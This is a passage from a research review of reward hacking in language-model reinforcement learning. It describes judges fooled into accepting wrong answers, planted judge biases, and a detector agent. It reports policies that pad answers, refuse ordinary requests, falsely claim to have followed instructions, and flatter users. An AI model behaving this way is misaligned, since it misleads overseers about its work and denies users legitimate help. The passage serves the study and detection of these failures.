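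After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers, and the share of wrong answers that all three families accepted rose from 44% to 55%. Agreement between families therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, though these judges had at most 12 billion parameters, and a panel of frontier models might do better.

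The most effective remedy was to make the judge write down its own answer before using the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute the answer. This remedy needs a final answer to compare, which most chat requests don't have.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which they choose the judge's flaw themselves. The reward is

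$$R = J + \alpha b$$

where $J$ is an ordinary judge's score. The bonus $b$ is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the response and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The features were particular words, a fixed structure, blessing phrases and self-praise. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions.

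The planted feature provides part of the missing ground truth. Nobody can measure exactly how good a health answer is, but the experimenters know how much of its reward came from the planted feature and that this part was undeserved. The rest of the reward still comes from a language model with its own biases. The testbed can therefore show when the planted exploit appears, but not whether a response is good in other respects.

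Wang and colleagues date the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the feature both pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Six of the eight runs led to exploitation.

| Task | Planted feature | Starting step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
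| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Fixed structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in responses the ordinary judge rated good and in those it rated poor during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good responses. Policies tended to exploit features with higher ratios sooner (rank correlation −0.83), though with six runs this could be chance. Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, which explained which triggers spread in arithmetic, applies the same idea but uses an exact checker to decide which outputs are good.

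The policy didn't exploit blessing phrases in the instruction task or a fixed structure in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced these features in those tasks, which would fit Lyu and colleagues' finding about exposure. Policies therefore seem to learn to exploit flaws in much the same way in both settings. But the experiment can't show that real judges have the same flaws in both, because the researchers supplied the flaws.

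The damage was clearest where a program could check the results. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3%, while one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7%. But on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the responses, the self-praising policy scored higher (10.5 against 8.5).

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to detect exploitation from training logs. It could read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early responses with late ones and estimated the step where exploitation started to within 20 steps on average. A general coding agent using the same model was off by 33. A simpler monitor that examined each sampled step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Every run contained exploitation, so the comparison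 doesn't measure false alarms.

### Gains can transfer even if robustness doesn't

Yin and colleagues ran a larger experiment that varied the prompts and the reward separately, and it produced the chat-trained policy that nearly matched a math-trained one on MATH500. The web prompts are questions from many fields with reference answers, so a learned checker could grade them.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
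|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Math | Rule-based checker | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% |
| Web | Learned checker | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Math and code improved by similar amounts regardless of the prompts and reward. Chat improved greatly only with a reward model, and the gains grew as the prompts became more open-ended. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but also scored the chat-trained policy well above the math-trained one (21.9% vs. 8.9%).

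These results show that training in one domain can help in another, but they give little evidence about how hard a policy can optimize before the reward model fails. Each policy trained for only 60 iterations, and the chat score was still rising as Yin and colleagues added prompts and training time.

The math gains aren't strong evidence that the reward tracked correctness either, since even random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 score.

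### Five exploits compared

"Arose" means that policies developed the behavior without a planted bonus or training examples. "Planted" means that the researchers supplied one or the other.

| Exploit | Tasks with exact gold | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | arose | arose |
| Empty or safe answers | empty answers arose | refusals and disclaimers arose |
| Confident style | convincing errors arose, but confident wording earned little | not tested separately |
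| Self-praise | arose in instruction following, planted in math | planted |
| Flattery | not seen | arose |

**Padding** has the best evidence in both settings. Policies trained on summed step scores padded their math solutions, and their accuracy fell, as measured by the answer checker. In the medical rubric run, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. *RLAR* (2026) reports that policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than policies trained partly on rule-based rewards. In chat, however, someone has to judge whether the extra text is useless, and the medical responses did become more complete. Padding isn't universal in math. The wrong answers that fooled Zhou's Qwen judge became shorter, while a Gemma policy's outputs became longer in the three runs, out of five, where exploitation appeared.

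**Empty or safe answers** look similar in the two settings but earn reward for different reasons. A math policy could get full marks from a PRM with one harmless sentence, because it contained no wrong step. The closest match in chat is the Llama policy that refused ordinary requests, but it had to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. The medical policy added safe-sounding text to its answers. It met 60% of the criteria that require a disclaimer, such as advice to see a doctor, up from 26%. This was the largest increase for any type of criterion, but judges without the rubric rated the policy's safety slightly lower than before.

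A repeated phrase doesn't always mean the answer is bad. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), the smallest Qwen policy began nearly every response with "Unfortunately", yet many of those responses were truthful.

**Confident style** has surprisingly little support as an exploit. Words such as "Clearly" barely affected PRM scores in Shihab and colleagues' tests. Zhou's judges accepted wrong answers that were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors, so plausible content fooled them more than a confident tone did. None of the chat experiments here separates confidence from length, formatting or politeness. CHERRL's blessing phrases affect tone but don't express certainty.

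Self-praise is the best link between the two settings, because a program can check some of chat users' instructions. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy against Rubric-ARM, a reward model that compares responses using a rubric but can't run code. On IFEval, the trained policy ended 133 of 541 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of these claimed to have followed the instructions. Before this training, the policy ended 10 responses this way, and one made that claim.

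The policy's strict IFEval score fell from 72.1% to 63.4%, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 52.9 to 62.0. Adjusting for style removed most of the Arena-Hard gain. The drop on IFEval seems to come largely from the added remarks. Under IFEval's looser scoring, which ignores an extra first or last line, the trained policy scored 75.4% and the original 74.5%.

Liu and Wang also trained policies against a judge that runs a program to check requirements such as word limits. Those policies made at most two claims of compliance, which makes sense because claiming to meet a word limit doesn't change the word count. In Lyu and colleagues' math runs, a bare claim of correctness was one of the patterns that spread, but only after they had fine-tuned the policy to write it.

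**Flattery** appears only in open-ended tasks. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how reward models learn to favor responses that agree with the user, and cites evidence that training then strengthens this tendency. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies trained against a small Qwen judge wrote long, overly polite replies that kept affirming what the other speaker said. When the researchers added a length-based reward to stop this, other exploits appeared. The exploits worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a judge that wasn't used in training.

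Math experiments may have missed flattery because an ordinary math problem contains no opinion to agree with. Researchers could add one by having the user suggest a wrong answer. They could then train a policy against a reward model and use the answer checker to count how often the policy agrees with the user.
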